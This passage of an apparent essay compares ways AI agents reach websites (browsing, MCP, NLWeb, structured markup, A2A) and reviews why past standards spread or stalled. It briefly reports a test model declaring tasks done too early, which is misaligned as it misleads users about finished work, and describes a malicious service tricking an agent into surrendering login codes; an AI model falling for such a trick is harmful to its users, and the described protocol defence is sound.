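But the retrieval agent had two advantages that had little to do with plain text. Its index covered all four shops, so one query searched them all. The MCP and NLWeb agents had to query each shop separately, and made four to six queries per task on average. The researchers also gave the retrieval agent purpose-built functions for filling carts and paying, which a search engine's index would not provide on the real web. And Lucy couldn't use a crawled index to find out which of Dr. Hartman's appointments were still free this afternoon.

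The experiment also used publishers' markup. The researchers' benchmark took its product offers from Schema.org data that real shops had published and Common Crawl had collected.

### Whether better models close the gap

If browsing is worse only because models are bad at it, the gap should shrink as they improve. GPT-5 was the strongest of the four models overall, and its F1 scores give a mixed answer:

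| Type of task | HTML browsing | Crawled text | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a specific product | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Find products from a vague description | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Find the cheapest offer | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Fill the cart or check out | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

On vague requests, browsing with GPT-5 beat both interfaces that the shops had to build, while browsing with GPT-4.1 scored only 0.49. Browsing was about level with the other interfaces when searching for the cheapest offer, but it stayed well behind on specific products, where the gap was as large for GPT-5 as for GPT-4.1.

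Browsing probably didn't cause the low score for carts and checkouts, because the older GPT-4.1 completed all of those tasks by clicking. Each row also covers only about 15 to 26 tasks, so a few failures can change a score noticeably.

GPT-5 still took almost nine minutes per task when browsing, compared with one to two minutes with the other interfaces, and browsing used at least twice as many tokens. A better model may find the right product on an ordinary page, but it has to process every page it visits to get there.

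All four models are now more than a year old. Experiments with newer ones have compared different interfaces, and they come up below.

### Hidden markup and readable text

A small clinic is unlikely to set up an MCP or NLWeb server, but it may well have a plug-in that writes JSON-LD. Volpini, Raad and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Linked Data as a Memory Layer for Agent-Orchestrated Retrieval*, tested whether such markup helps a model answer questions. They work for WordLift, a company whose business is structured data for websites, so they had a commercial interest in finding that it helps.

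The study used 349 questions about 158 entities, such as restaurants and products, from four sites: a blog, a legal funding company, an Austrian tourist region and an outdoor equipment shop. Each entity's page had several versions. One was plain HTML without JSON-LD, one kept the JSON-LD, and an "enhanced" version presented the facts as readable text and added visible links and instructions for agents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions, either from a single search or as an agent that could search repeatedly, follow links and query the sites' knowledge graphs. Another Gemini model graded the answers for accuracy from 1 to 5.

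| Version of the page | Single search | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain HTML | 3.62 | 4.36 |
| HTML with JSON-LD | 3.89 | 4.40 |
| Facts written out as text | 4.69 | 4.70 |

Volpini and colleagues report a gain of 0.17 points from JSON-LD in a single search, although their averages differ by 0.27. Both figures are small compared with the gain of about one point from writing the facts out. JSON-LD made almost no difference for the agent.

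The results for individual sites help explain this. The tourist region's plain pages gave many of a restaurant's properties only as URIs, which a model can't interpret without looking them up. Once the page had the same information in words, accuracy in a single search rose from 2.19 to 4.92. The outdoor shop's pages already showed customers names, prices and descriptions, and accuracy there barely changed, from 4.92 to 4.91.

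The test put JSON-LD at a disadvantage. The search system indexed only about the first 20,000 characters of each page, and the JSON-LD typically began around character 18,500, so the system often cut off some or all of it. A search engine that extracts JSON-LD separately, as Google does, might make better use of it. The test also favored the enhanced pages, because the extra facts and the correct answers came from the same structured data.

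Even so, the results support stating the clinic's opening hours and insurance plans in plain words on the page. Patients benefit too, so the clinic would have a reason to do this even if no agent ever visited.

### Markup as a filter

Markup can also help by narrowing down which pages an agent searches. *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (Chen, Alrashed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 58 short requests for data, such as "air quality baltimore". It compared two agents, both running Gemini 2.5 Pro. One searched Google's general web index, and the other searched Google Dataset Search, which holds 90 million records from pages whose publishers had described a dataset in markup. The researchers all work at Google, which built Dataset Search, and one of them, Alon Halevy, co-wrote the 2009 case for learning from raw text.

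Each agent could return up to three datasets per request. A result counted as fully usable if it was highly relevant, offered machine-readable data, and was on a page with a proper metadata record. Fully usable results made up 46.4% of those from Dataset Search (52 of 112) and 28.0% of those from the general web (46 of 164). The general agent more often returned articles about data, or portals where someone would have to search again.

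But the Dataset Search agent found nothing for 18 of the 58 requests, while the general agent found nothing for only two. The Dataset Search agent found 52 usable datasets and the general agent found 46, a much smaller gap than the difference in percentages. The standard also favoured Dataset Search a little, because it collects pages with metadata records. A fairer measure is the share of results with machine-readable data, which was 71.4% for Dataset Search and 48.7% for the general web. About 60% of each agent's results were relevant.

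Google had filtered the collection with a statistical classifier, discarding roughly 80% of the pages with dataset markup because the markup was invalid or misused. Doctorow had warned that publishers' metadata would be unreliable in this way. An agent that encountered the same markup on the open web would have to do the filtering itself.

Chen and colleagues recommend that agents search the metadata first and go to the open web if they find nothing. This seems sensible where someone has already built and cleaned a metadata collection. Lucy's agent would need a collection that lists the insurance plans each clinic accepts, and publishers rarely mark up such details.

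### Clicking buttons or calling functions

Lucy's errand ends with a booking, so her agent also has to act. Jiang, Xi and colleagues at Microsoft and two universities argue in *Position* (2026) that websites should offer "web verbs", which are named functions with defined inputs and outputs, such as one that takes two addresses and returns the distance between them. A site's owner could write a verb, or an outside developer could write one by automating the clicks a person would make. The paper treats NLWeb as a solution that handles content but not actions.

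It also argues that stronger models won't make ordinary browsing good enough, because browsing takes many small steps and errors accumulate. The browsing agents in the shops averaged 23 steps per task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently, an agent completes 23 steps without an error 79% of the time, and 100 steps only 37% of the time. However, a better model makes fewer errors per step, and an agent can often notice a mistake and go back. Error accumulation is therefore a good reason to prefer shorter sequences, but it doesn't show that long ones will stay unreliable.

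In one of the paper's examples, a traveller asks for hotels in Anchorage, ranked by their total distance to a list of museums. With web verbs, the agent wrote a short program that looked up the distance from each hotel to each museum and added them. A browsing agent clicked through the sites without error, but it planned a single route through all the museums and used the length of that route instead of the sum of the distances. Jiang and colleagues blame the interface, but a browsing agent that recorded each distance and then ran the same program would also have been right. Two chosen examples also can't show how often agents make this mistake.

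*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) measured the difference on 440 tasks in 18 applications, nearly all of them desktop programs. Some agents could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard, while others could make changes only through application-specific commands. Both kinds had the same goals and starting points, and the same software checked their results.

| Agent | Tasks fully completed | Time per task |
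|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, screen | 59.1% | 456 s |
| GPT-5.4, commands | 24.3% | 254 s |
| GPT-5.5, commands | 48.2% | 188 s |
| GPT-5.5, repaired commands | 69.3% | 163 s |

The commands did worse mainly because many were missing or did not work as documented. The original set could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the checking software tested. Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 repair the commands, guided by those same conditions, and the commands outperformed the screen. The 69.3% is an upper bound, because people who write commands for real users don't know in advance exactly what those users will want.

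Each interface made different tasks easy. Command agents could create a four-page diagram by naming its pages, boxes and connections, but agents that had to draw it with a mouse ran out of steps. Screen agents could add chapter labels to an audio file through the program's menus, but none of the command agents managed it with the original commands. A clinic's booking function might lack a way to request two sessions a week, even though the form on its website has one. When the form is incomplete, patients complain and somebody fixes it, but a function for agents gets that attention only once enough agents use it.

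Even a working function helps only if the agent calls it. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 309 computer tasks, with screen control alone and with the same MCP tools added. The tools raised the success rate of the version that reasons before acting from 30.5% to 34.5%. They lowered the other version's rate from 25.4% to 19.5%, because it ignored the tools, made up tool names or declared success too early.

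The reasoning version called a tool on only 24% of the tasks for which one was available. When Fan and colleagues rewarded tool use during further training, the rate of use on spreadsheet tasks rose from 3% to 33%, but accuracy on new tasks did not improve. These models have only 8 billion parameters, and larger ones probably choose better. But in the benchmark's original evaluation, even strong models called tools on only 36.3% of the tasks.

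### Structure that the reader's software can make

So far, the useful structure has come from the publisher or whoever wrote the commands. The software in *WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) produces it from ordinary web pages, using fixed rules and no language model to convert each page into labelled objects. Suppose the clinic's booking form has a drop-down menu labelled "Type of appointment". In the page's HTML, the label, the menu and its options are separate elements. The software combines them into one object showing what the agent can choose and what the choice is for. The agent can then refer to that object by a short address without rereading the whole page.

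Kim and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from July 2026, and compared the new software with three other ways of giving the model web access. On a benchmark of tasks within websites, the agent completed 67.9% with the new software and 57.8% with the best alternative. On a benchmark that required collecting facts from many sites into tables, F1 was 0.782 against 0.745. The cost was about the same or slightly lower. When they removed the links between pieces of information and the actions associated with them, performance on the tasks within websites fell and costs rose.

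A model from 2026 can therefore still benefit from structure. But the only markup the publishers in this experiment had contributed was ordinary HTML tags. Publishers already write those tags so that menus and forms work for people, so supplying them for agents adds nothing to C in the earlier inequality.

### How often models get markup wrong

HTML has tags for menus and headings but none for insurance plans, so a person or a model has to write out the clinic's plans before a program can use them as data. Leading models now almost always get the format right. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on writing JSON that follows a schema, which specifies the required fields and their types. The output broke the schema 13% of the time, and a program could not parse it at all 8% of the time. On a different test a year later, *The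 Structured Output Benchmark*, GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.97% of the time, and the median for 21 models was 97.5%.

But even models that followed the schema more than 97% of the time got between 17% and 31% of the values wrong. At 83% accuracy, a record with a dozen fields would be entirely correct only about 11% of the time (0.83¹²) if the errors were independent. The clinic's page is probably easier than the benchmark's sources, judging by models' high scores on film and university sites.

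Ontologies are harder to check because the model also has to choose the terms and the relations between them. A validator will accept `equivalentClass` where the right relation is `subClassOf`, the mistake that made Riverside look full. Two results roughly indicate how well models do such work. The models that Iyer and colleagues tested did far worse when they had to name the facts themselves. Similarly, the application commands, which a framework generated automatically, covered little more than a third of what the tasks needed. GPT-5.5's repairs raised the overall success rate but lowered it for documents (from 64.1% to 56.4%) and spreadsheets (from 47.2% to 41.7%).

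Human markup is a low standard to meet, since Google discarded so much of it for Dataset Search. Markup that a model drafts and the publisher checks could well be better than what either would produce alone. The office manager could check a dozen fields in a minute and correct both the model's mistakes and the clinic's own, which an agent reading the page usually can't detect. C then falls to about a minute of the manager's time, repeated whenever something changes. The draft does not raise p or G, the chance and size of the benefit, so the clinic still needs some service that rewards it for publishing the markup.

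## What other technical standards show about adoption

The semantic web required a lot of work from publishers, offered few rewards, and had fragile reasoning and unreliable servers, all at once. Its history alone therefore can't show which of these problems mattered most, or whether a standard with only one of them would also have stalled. Some standards with different combinations of problems did spread.

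Thaler and Aboba (2008) looked for patterns in eight case studies in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218), written as guidance for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. They counted a protocol as successful if it met its original goals and came into wide use. The most important factors at the start were that the protocol met a real need and that early adopters benefited even before the rest of the internet adopted it. Between rivals that were similar in these respects, free code and open specifications often determined which succeeded.

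Technical quality had little effect on adoption at first. WEP, the first encryption for Wi-Fi, spread despite its bad design because there was no alternative and each network's owner could turn it on without asking anyone else.

Thaler and Aboba also call the chicken-and-egg problem a symptom of failure. They say the cause is the lack of a chain of parties who each gain from taking the next step. On this view, clinics and insurers waited for each other only because none of them stood to gain from going first.

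### A common language for agents

Researchers had been trying to get agents from different developers to communicate since before the semantic web. KQML, an agent language from a DARPA research programme of the early 1990s, attached a standard set of labels to each message. *The KQML Language* illustrates this with a query about IBM's share price. The label `ask-one` marks the message as a request for one answer, and other labels specify the receiver, the language of the question and the vocabulary it uses.

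In 1996 a group of companies set up the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which developed a similar language called ACL. Poslad (2007), in *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction*, shows a message that books a hotel suite. A request to Dr. Hartman's clinic in the same style might look like this:

```
(request
  :sender     lucy-agent
  :receiver   clinic-agent
  :protocol   FIPA-Request
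  :language   FIPA-SL0
  :ontology   Physio
  :content    (book-appointment :therapist DrHartman :day Monday))
```

The first word gives the type of message. FIPA defined about twenty types, including `propose`, `refuse` and `subscribe`, while Poslad counts two basic types for most web interaction and four for databases. The `:protocol` line names the conversation pattern, in which Lucy's agent should receive an agreement or a refusal, and then a report of the result.

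FIPA also gave each type a formal meaning in a logic of beliefs and intentions. For an `inform` message that contains the statement p, the core of the definition is:

```
before sending:    the sender believes p
intended effect:   the receiver believes p
```

No outside program can inspect an agent's beliefs, so nobody could test whether an agent was following the definition. FIPA assumed that agents were sincere, which Poslad considers unrealistic in commerce. A clinic short of patients could falsely "inform" Lucy's agent that it took PlanA. According to Poslad, most developers ignored the logic and let the conversation pattern determine what a message meant.

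The larger gap was in the `:ontology` line. FIPA provided a place to name a vocabulary, but it did not supply one for physiotherapy or require a particular language for writing one. If the clinic's agent had no definition of `Physio`, it could parse the message correctly but could not interpret `book-appointment`.

Agentcities was an international test network that began in 2001 with European Union funding. *Agent Communication Semantics for Open Environments*, by Willmott, Dale and Charlton, describes an early stage at which 40 agent platforms had registered and 30 were running regularly. All of them used FIPA's standard, but the participants still had to choose a language for the content of messages (they evaluated five), a language for ontologies and a notation for conversations. *Testbed for Worldwide Agent Network*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, lists the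 vocabularies the project then wrote for hotels, restaurants, cinemas, banking and other subjects. Petrova and colleagues conclude that agents that complied with the standard still needed agreements outside it before they could work together.

Willmott and colleagues expected communication on the Agentcities network to be "fragmented, inconsistent" at first and to need a lot of human intervention. The message format worked fairly well. In tests in 1999 and 2001, three independently written FIPA platforms needed only minor changes to exchange messages, and almost 150 systems had joined the network by the end of the project.

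But FIPA's agents fit poorly with the web that businesses were building. The early specifications relied on a message transport that was ill-suited to firewalls, and the agents had to keep track of long conversations, while web servers treat each request separately. Poslad found 80 projects using FIPA in a 2003 survey. By 2007, only one of the five open-source toolkits was still active.

### Web services and their public directory

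Companies took a more modest approach with web services, which are programs that other programs can call over the web. Three standards each described part of a service. Suppose the clinic offers a booking service. A file in the Web Services Description Language (WSDL) would give the service's address and list its inputs, a date and a patient number. An entry in a directory called UDDI would list the clinic and link to that file. A description in OWL-S, an ontology for services written in OWL, would specify that the patient needs a referral before booking and that the slot is no longer free afterwards.

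UDDI's backers announced the project in September 2000, and IBM, Microsoft and SAP were among the companies that ran its public registry. eWeek's *Web Services Registry Open for Business* reported that the registry had launched as a free yellow pages for businesses. Toufic Boubez, who co-wrote the specification, called it an essential part of the future of computing.

Anyone could register a service, and nobody checked the entries. Kim and Rosu examined the registry every week from August 2003 to January 2004 for *A Survey of Public Web Services*. It held about 1,200 services, and about 67% of them had no WSDL file to download. About 16% of the rest were down, which left roughly 330 that a program could have used. Registrations rose slightly over the six months, but the number with a valid file fell.

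The companies closed the public UDDI registry in January 2006. *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (2005), a post on a Microsoft staff blog, called the registry a tragedy of the commons because it had no direct funding and so no one to enforce quality or remove dead entries.

Meanwhile, search engines had begun to find WSDL files on their own. In *Investigating Web Services on the World Wide Web*, Al-Masri and Mahmoud compared the search engines with the remaining public registries in October 2006 and again a year later.

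| Where they looked | October 2006 | October 2007 | Working descriptions in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDDI registries | 1,248 | 1,405 | 242 (17%) |
| Search engines | 951 | 3,672 | 2,942 (80%) |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to UDDI because its main registry had already closed, but Kim and Rosu had found mostly dead entries while it was still running. A search engine revisits the pages it lists and drops those that have disappeared, and a clinic doesn't have to register anything to be found.

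WSDL files were also easy to produce, because common programming tools generated them automatically, as plug-ins later did for Schema.org markup. With OWL-S, somebody had to write out the logic of each service by hand, before there was any widely used program to read it. In *Web Service Discovery* (2006), Bachlechner, Lausen and colleagues, who were semantic web researchers themselves, recommended ordinary search and simple standard vocabularies for public services. They thought rich formal descriptions belonged in semi-closed settings, such as a network connecting a company to its partners. The number of papers on semantic web services nevertheless kept growing until 2008, two years after the registry closed.

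### TCP/IP, the web and RSS

TCP/IP is the family of protocols that carries data across the internet. IP gets each packet of data to the right address, and TCP resends lost packets. In the late 1970s, international standards bodies began work on a rival to TCP/IP, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which divided networking into seven layers. OSI had strong official support, and from 1990 the US government required federal agencies to specify it when they bought network equipment.

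DARPA paid for an implementation of TCP/IP in BSD, a version of the Unix operating system, and others built on that code. Thaler and Aboba think this is why IP prevailed over competitors such as OSI and Novell's IPX, even though they consider IPX to have been the better design at first.

TCP/IP doesn't fit well with the rule that early adopters should benefit on their own. A machine on the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, couldn't switch alone and stay connected to the others, so the network's managers set 1 January 1983 as the date for everyone to switch. This was feasible because the network was still small. By the time products for the rival OSI protocols were ready, they had a large installed base of TCP/IP to replace.

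The web needed no such date. Berners-Lee designed it about a decade before he proposed Lucy's agent. Its main parts are HTTP, which fetches pages, and HTML, which describes how they are laid out. Early browsers could also open files on the older FTP and Gopher systems, so they were useful even to someone who had no web pages to visit. A physics department could publish a page and benefit as soon as one colleague read it. Unlike Gopher, the web had no registration process. A broken link didn't stop the rest of a page from working, and browsers displayed badly written HTML as well as they could.

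HTTP and HTML had serious gaps too. At first, pages had no graphics and passwords travelled unencrypted. Thaler and Aboba think such flaws would have stopped the IETF from approving the two standards in 2008.

RSS is a format for news feeds. Each feed is a small file of headlines and links that a site's software updates automatically. One site and one reader are enough to make it useful. In 1999, Netscape based the first version of RSS on RDF, but the most popular later version dropped RDF for plain XML. Fewer people read headlines through RSS now than in the 2000s, but podcasts still depend on it.

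### Nine standards compared

The table below scores each standard on five factors, with 2 for favourable, 1 for mixed and 0 for unfavourable:

- **Cost.** How little the first adopter has to spend.
- **Benefit.** How much an adopter gains before most others have joined.
- **Fit.** How well the standard works with systems that people already run.
- **Upkeep.** Whether those who benefit also pay to keep it working.
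- **Errors.** How well the system copes with other people's mistakes.

The first three come almost directly from Thaler and Aboba. Upkeep extends their observation that adoption is easiest when the people who do the work also benefit. They treat robustness to errors as part of good technical design, which they found unimportant to a standard's early success. Robustness probably matters more for shared data, where one publisher's mistake can spoil an answer that draws on twenty others.

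| Standard | Cost | Benefit | Fit | Upkeep | Errors | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP with HTML | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | Spread |
| RSS | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | Spread |
| TCP/IP | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Spread |
| WSDL | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | Partial |
| OSI | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | Stalled |
| KQML and FIPA ACL | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Stalled |
| UDDI (public registry) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Stalled |
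| OWL-S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Stalled |
| Semantic web | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Stalled |

The semantic web gets a 1 for fit because it reused web addresses and HTTP but needed data that ordinary sites didn't have. It gets zeros because publishers had to write the markup by hand, the benefits depended on everyone else adopting it and went mostly to others, and a single contradiction could break the reasoning. Schema.org would score far higher because search engines rewarded each publisher that used it, whether or not other sites did.

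The totals match the outcomes, except that WSDL ties with TCP/IP. WSDL did well inside companies, but developers of public services largely moved to simpler interfaces that exchange JSON over HTTP. A standard with a good score can therefore still lose users to a simpler successor. Adding up the scores also treats the five factors as equally important, and there is no good reason to think they are.

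TCP/IP and OSI are the closest thing in the table to a controlled comparison. They did the same job and have the same scores for benefit, upkeep and errors, so TCP/IP probably won because of cost and fit. Both favoured TCP/IP because it already had working code and users. The semantic web has no close rival for a similar comparison, because no other plan for a machine-readable web succeeded in its place until language models could read ordinary pages.

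### How the comparison can mislead

Anyone scoring these standards today knows which ones won, and this affects the scores. In 2001 the public UDDI registry would probably have got a 2 for upkeep, because some of the world's richest software companies were running it. Its score of 0 comes from later measurements of dead entries. No such measurements exist for a new standard, so its scores will be less accurate than the table makes them look.

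A standard's backers can also redefine its goal in hindsight. When the companies closed the registry, their joint statement, OASIS's *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition*, said that the registry's primary purpose had been to prove that the specifications worked, and that this goal had been "met and far exceeded", with more than 50,000 entries. Tilkov (2005), in *UDDI Public Cloud Discontinued*, agreed with another blogger that this was "pure revisionist history". The registry did show that the companies' directories could exchange entries, but at its launch businesses had expected to use it to find each other's services. Forecasters can best guard against this kind of revision by writing down what would count as success, and by when, before the results are in.

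The date of an assessment matters because slow starts are common. Thaler and Aboba recommend waiting five to ten years before judging an average protocol, since every protocol begins with no implementations and no users. Even ten years can be too short for a broader technology. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen point out that neural networks went through several cycles of hype and disappointment before their breakthrough in the 2010s, so a survey in 2005 could have classed them as a failure.

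The choice of cases introduces another bias. OSI is famous because governments and large companies spent years on it, and HTTP because almost everybody uses it. Most proposed standards disappear without anyone writing a case study, so the usual success rate may be much lower than three in nine. Thaler and Aboba chose their cases to illustrate the factors they discuss, and say they included enough to justify their conclusions. The cases therefore show how the factors work but can't independently test them.

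The nine cases aren't independent either. OWL-S was written in OWL and aimed at the same kind of agent as the semantic web, so whatever stopped one would have hindered the other, and counting them separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The last difficulty is how to treat standards that partly succeeded. UDDI continued inside companies as a feature of Windows Server and other products. OSI lost as a whole, but the certificates that secure web pages use X.509, a format from the same family of standards. Multicast, one of Thaler and Aboba's cases, sends one stream of data to many receivers. It failed across the whole internet because every router along the way had to support it, but it has done far better within single local networks. The semantic web also survives mainly inside single organisations and specialist communities.

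Most of the nine standards succeeded if any lasting use counts as success, but only three achieved what their designers predicted. The first count matters more to a hospital choosing a format for its own records, and the second to someone building an agent like Lucy's.

### Turning the table into a probability

Suppose a group of companies announces a new standard, and a forecaster wants the probability that it will reach the general use its designers predict within ten years. Three of the nine standards in the table did, so the forecaster could start at 33%, or odds of 1 to 2. Bayes' rule then adjusts the odds for each feature of the new standard:

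```
new odds  =  old odds  ×  P(feature | spread) / P(feature | did not spread)
```

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. It is above 1 if the feature is more common among standards that spread than among those that don't, and below 1 if it is less common. The percentages that follow are illustrative.

First, a single adopter of the new standard benefits without waiting for others to adopt it. Suppose 60% of standards that spread have this feature, compared with 20% of those that don't spread. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises the odds that the new standard will spread from 1:2 to 3:2, a probability of 60%.

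Second, nobody who benefits from the standard is paying for its upkeep. If this is true of 30% of standards that spread and 60% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is ½, and the odds that the standard spreads fall from 3:2 to 3:4, a probability of 43%.

Ratios calculated directly from the table would be more extreme than the illustrative figures. Two of the three standards that spread scored 2 for benefit, compared with one of the other six, which gives a ratio of 4. None of the three that spread scored 0 for upkeep, compared with four of the other six. That ratio is zero, which taken literally would mean that no standard with unpaid upkeep could ever spread. Three successes are far too few to support that conclusion, so the illustrative figures are deliberately milder.

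Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that the features are independent within each group. They aren't independent in the table, since every standard that benefits a lone adopter also has someone paying for its upkeep. None of the nine standards has the combination in this example, so the table provides no direct evidence about it.

The choice of reference class, the set of past cases that supplies the starting probability, has an even larger effect. The next table changes only the class and keeps the same two ratios, which together multiply the odds by 1.5.

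| Reference class | Spread | Start | After both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine standards above | 3 of 9 | 33% | 43% |
| The same nine, with WSDL as a success | 4 of 9 | 44% | 55% |
| Thaler and Aboba's eight case studies | 6 of 8 | 75% | 82% |
| Those eight, plus three rivals that lost | 6 of 11 | 55% | 64% |
| Standards for strangers' software to find and understand each other | 0 of 4 | 17% | 23% |

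The success rate in the eight case studies is high partly because most of them cover a standard that beat its rivals. Adding the losers Gopher, IPX and TACACS+ (a protocol for controlling access to networks) lowers the starting figure by 20 percentage points. The last class consists of KQML with FIPA ACL, the public UDDI registry, OWL-S and the semantic web, none of which spread. For this class, the table uses Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure and gives 1 in 6. It doesn't start at 0% because no evidence could then change the forecast.

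The final estimates range from 23% to 82%, but the two features together move the first estimate by only ten points. A forecaster should therefore spend more effort choosing the class than refining the ratios. For standards that connect software, a good test is how much the two sides must agree on before their first exchange is useful. A browser and a web server need to agree only on how to request and display a page, because a person will interpret it. FIPA's agents also had to share the meaning of `book-appointment`. If a new standard needs that kind of agreement between strangers, the last row is the better starting point, unless something else can now supply the shared meaning.

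## What the record implies for agent protocols

In 2026 the Hartman and Strauss clinic could open its booking system to agents through either of two protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent pass a task to another. Both convey most of the meaning through descriptions in ordinary language, so strangers no longer have to agree on an ontology first. Some of the semantic web's other problems have come back.

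### One call in MCP

An MCP server is a program that offers functions, called tools. Lucy's agent reaches it through a client, the ordinary software that surrounds the language model. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the clinic's server might return this entry:

```
{
  "name": "book_appointment",
  "description": "Books a physiotherapy session. We take PlanA for
                  everything except sports massage.",
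  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "therapist": { "type": "string" },
      "date":      { "type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD" }
    },
    "required": ["date"]
  }
}
```

The client gives this entry to the model together with Lucy's request. The model decides that the tool fits and fills in the arguments, and the client sends the call:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
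  "params": {
    "name": "book_appointment",
    "arguments": { "therapist": "Dr. Hartman", "date": "2026-12-14" }
  }
}
```

The server books the slot and returns a sentence such as "Booked for Monday at 9:00", which the client passes to the model. If the date has passed, the server can return an error that explains this in plain words. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, recommends showing such errors to the model so that it can correct the call and retry.

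Ordinary software can check that `date` is a string, but it can't tell that the tool commits a patient to a visit or that PlanA won't pay for a massage; only the model interprets those parts.

### One task in A2A

A2A suits jobs in which the clinic's side has decisions of its own to make. Under the A2A specification, agents work together without showing each other their plans or tools. The clinic publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed address on its own domain. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields, and a minimal card might look like this:

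```
{
  "name": "Hartman and Strauss scheduling agent",
  "description": "Arranges courses of physiotherapy",
  "version": "1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{ "url": "https://clinic.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0" }],
  "capabilities": {},
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [{ "id": "plan-course", "name": "Plan a course of sessions",
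      "description": "Finds a series of appointments to suit a patient",
      "tags": ["physiotherapy", "booking"] }]
}
```

Lucy's agent reads the card and sends a message in English, asking for two sessions a week for her mother. The clinic's agent opens a task, shown here in simplified form:

```
{
  "id": "task-17",
  "contextId": "lucy-mother",
  "state": "input required",
  "history": ["(two messages so far)"],
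  "artifacts": []
}
```

The state means the clinic's agent needs information, in this case the name of the insurance plan. Bhagwat (2026), in *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?*, counts eight possible states. Once Lucy's agent answers, the state changes to working and later to completed, and the finished schedule appears under `artifacts`.

FIPA messages had a field for naming an ontology, and someone had to write that ontology. The description fields in MCP and A2A serve the same purpose, and any capable language model can read them.

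### The revision of July 2026

MCP began as a way to connect a desktop application to a program on the same computer, where both could easily keep track of their session. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* why this worked badly for remote servers. A client had to start with a handshake, and the server could then issue a session ID that the client repeated in every later request. If the clinic's software supplier ran three copies of its server, only the copy that issued the ID would have the session data for Lucy's agent. The supplier would have to send all the agent's requests to that copy or let all three share the data. FIPA's agents had fitted poorly with web servers for much the same reason.

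The revision of 28 July 2026 removed both the handshake and the session. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. If a booking takes two steps, the server returns a label and the model passes it back:

```
hold_slot("Dr. Hartman", "2026-12-14")   returns   hold_id = "h-381"
confirm_booking("h-381")
```

According to the official changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every server must now answer a `server/discover` call with its supported versions and features, but a client may use a tool without making that call first.

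The login rules became stricter too. Lucy's agent might hold logins for the clinic, the insurer and a rating service, and a malicious service could try to trick it into handing over a code from the insurer's login system. When a response includes its issuer's name, the client must now check that name before it redeems the code. The client also may not reuse one issuer's credentials with another. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate announcement notes that such attacks are more common where one client deals with many servers.

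These changes broke existing software, and PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) covered the effect on advertising companies. A server can support the old and new versions side by side, and the specification sets no date for retiring the old ones, as *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) points out. Individual features are better protected, because the maintainers must now wait at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it.

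### Members, listed servers and actual use

According to the project's blog, Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025. The AAIF's other founding projects were goose, an agent from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for instructions to coding agents.

A2A's governance is less clear. Petrova and colleagues write that the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) has absorbed it. Bhagwat records only that Google donated it to the Linux Foundation, the AAIF's parent. The AAIF publishes a guide to A2A, but that doesn't show who runs the project.

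The figures that people quote for MCP's success measure quite different things:

| Measure | Figure | Relation to use |
|---|---|---|
| AAIF members, October 2026 | 305 | A member need not run a server or an agent |
| Monthly downloads of MCP's main development kits, July 2026 | 400–500 million | Automated builds download the same kit again and again |
| Servers in the official registry, 22 August 2026 | 24,135 | Listing a server doesn't mean that anyone calls it |
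| Share of interactive queries at Honeycomb that agents make, July 2026 | Nearly 20% | Real use, but at one company |

The membership figure comes from the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), whose newer members include the Gates Foundation and the Royal Bank of Canada. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives the lower download figure and describes it as a fourfold rise within the year. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post from the same day gives "close to half-a-billion" and quotes Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) counted the servers and found 46% more than there had been 39 days earlier.

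Better data on use exist for a minority of servers. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) matched 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download statistics, but warned that downloads might mostly show which tools developers were trying out. Tools for IT work made up 90% of the downloads and 80% of the uses recorded on Smithery, a commercial marketplace for servers. *MCP-Eco* (2026), a dataset that links servers to the projects that have configured them, also warns against assuming that a configured connection is used.

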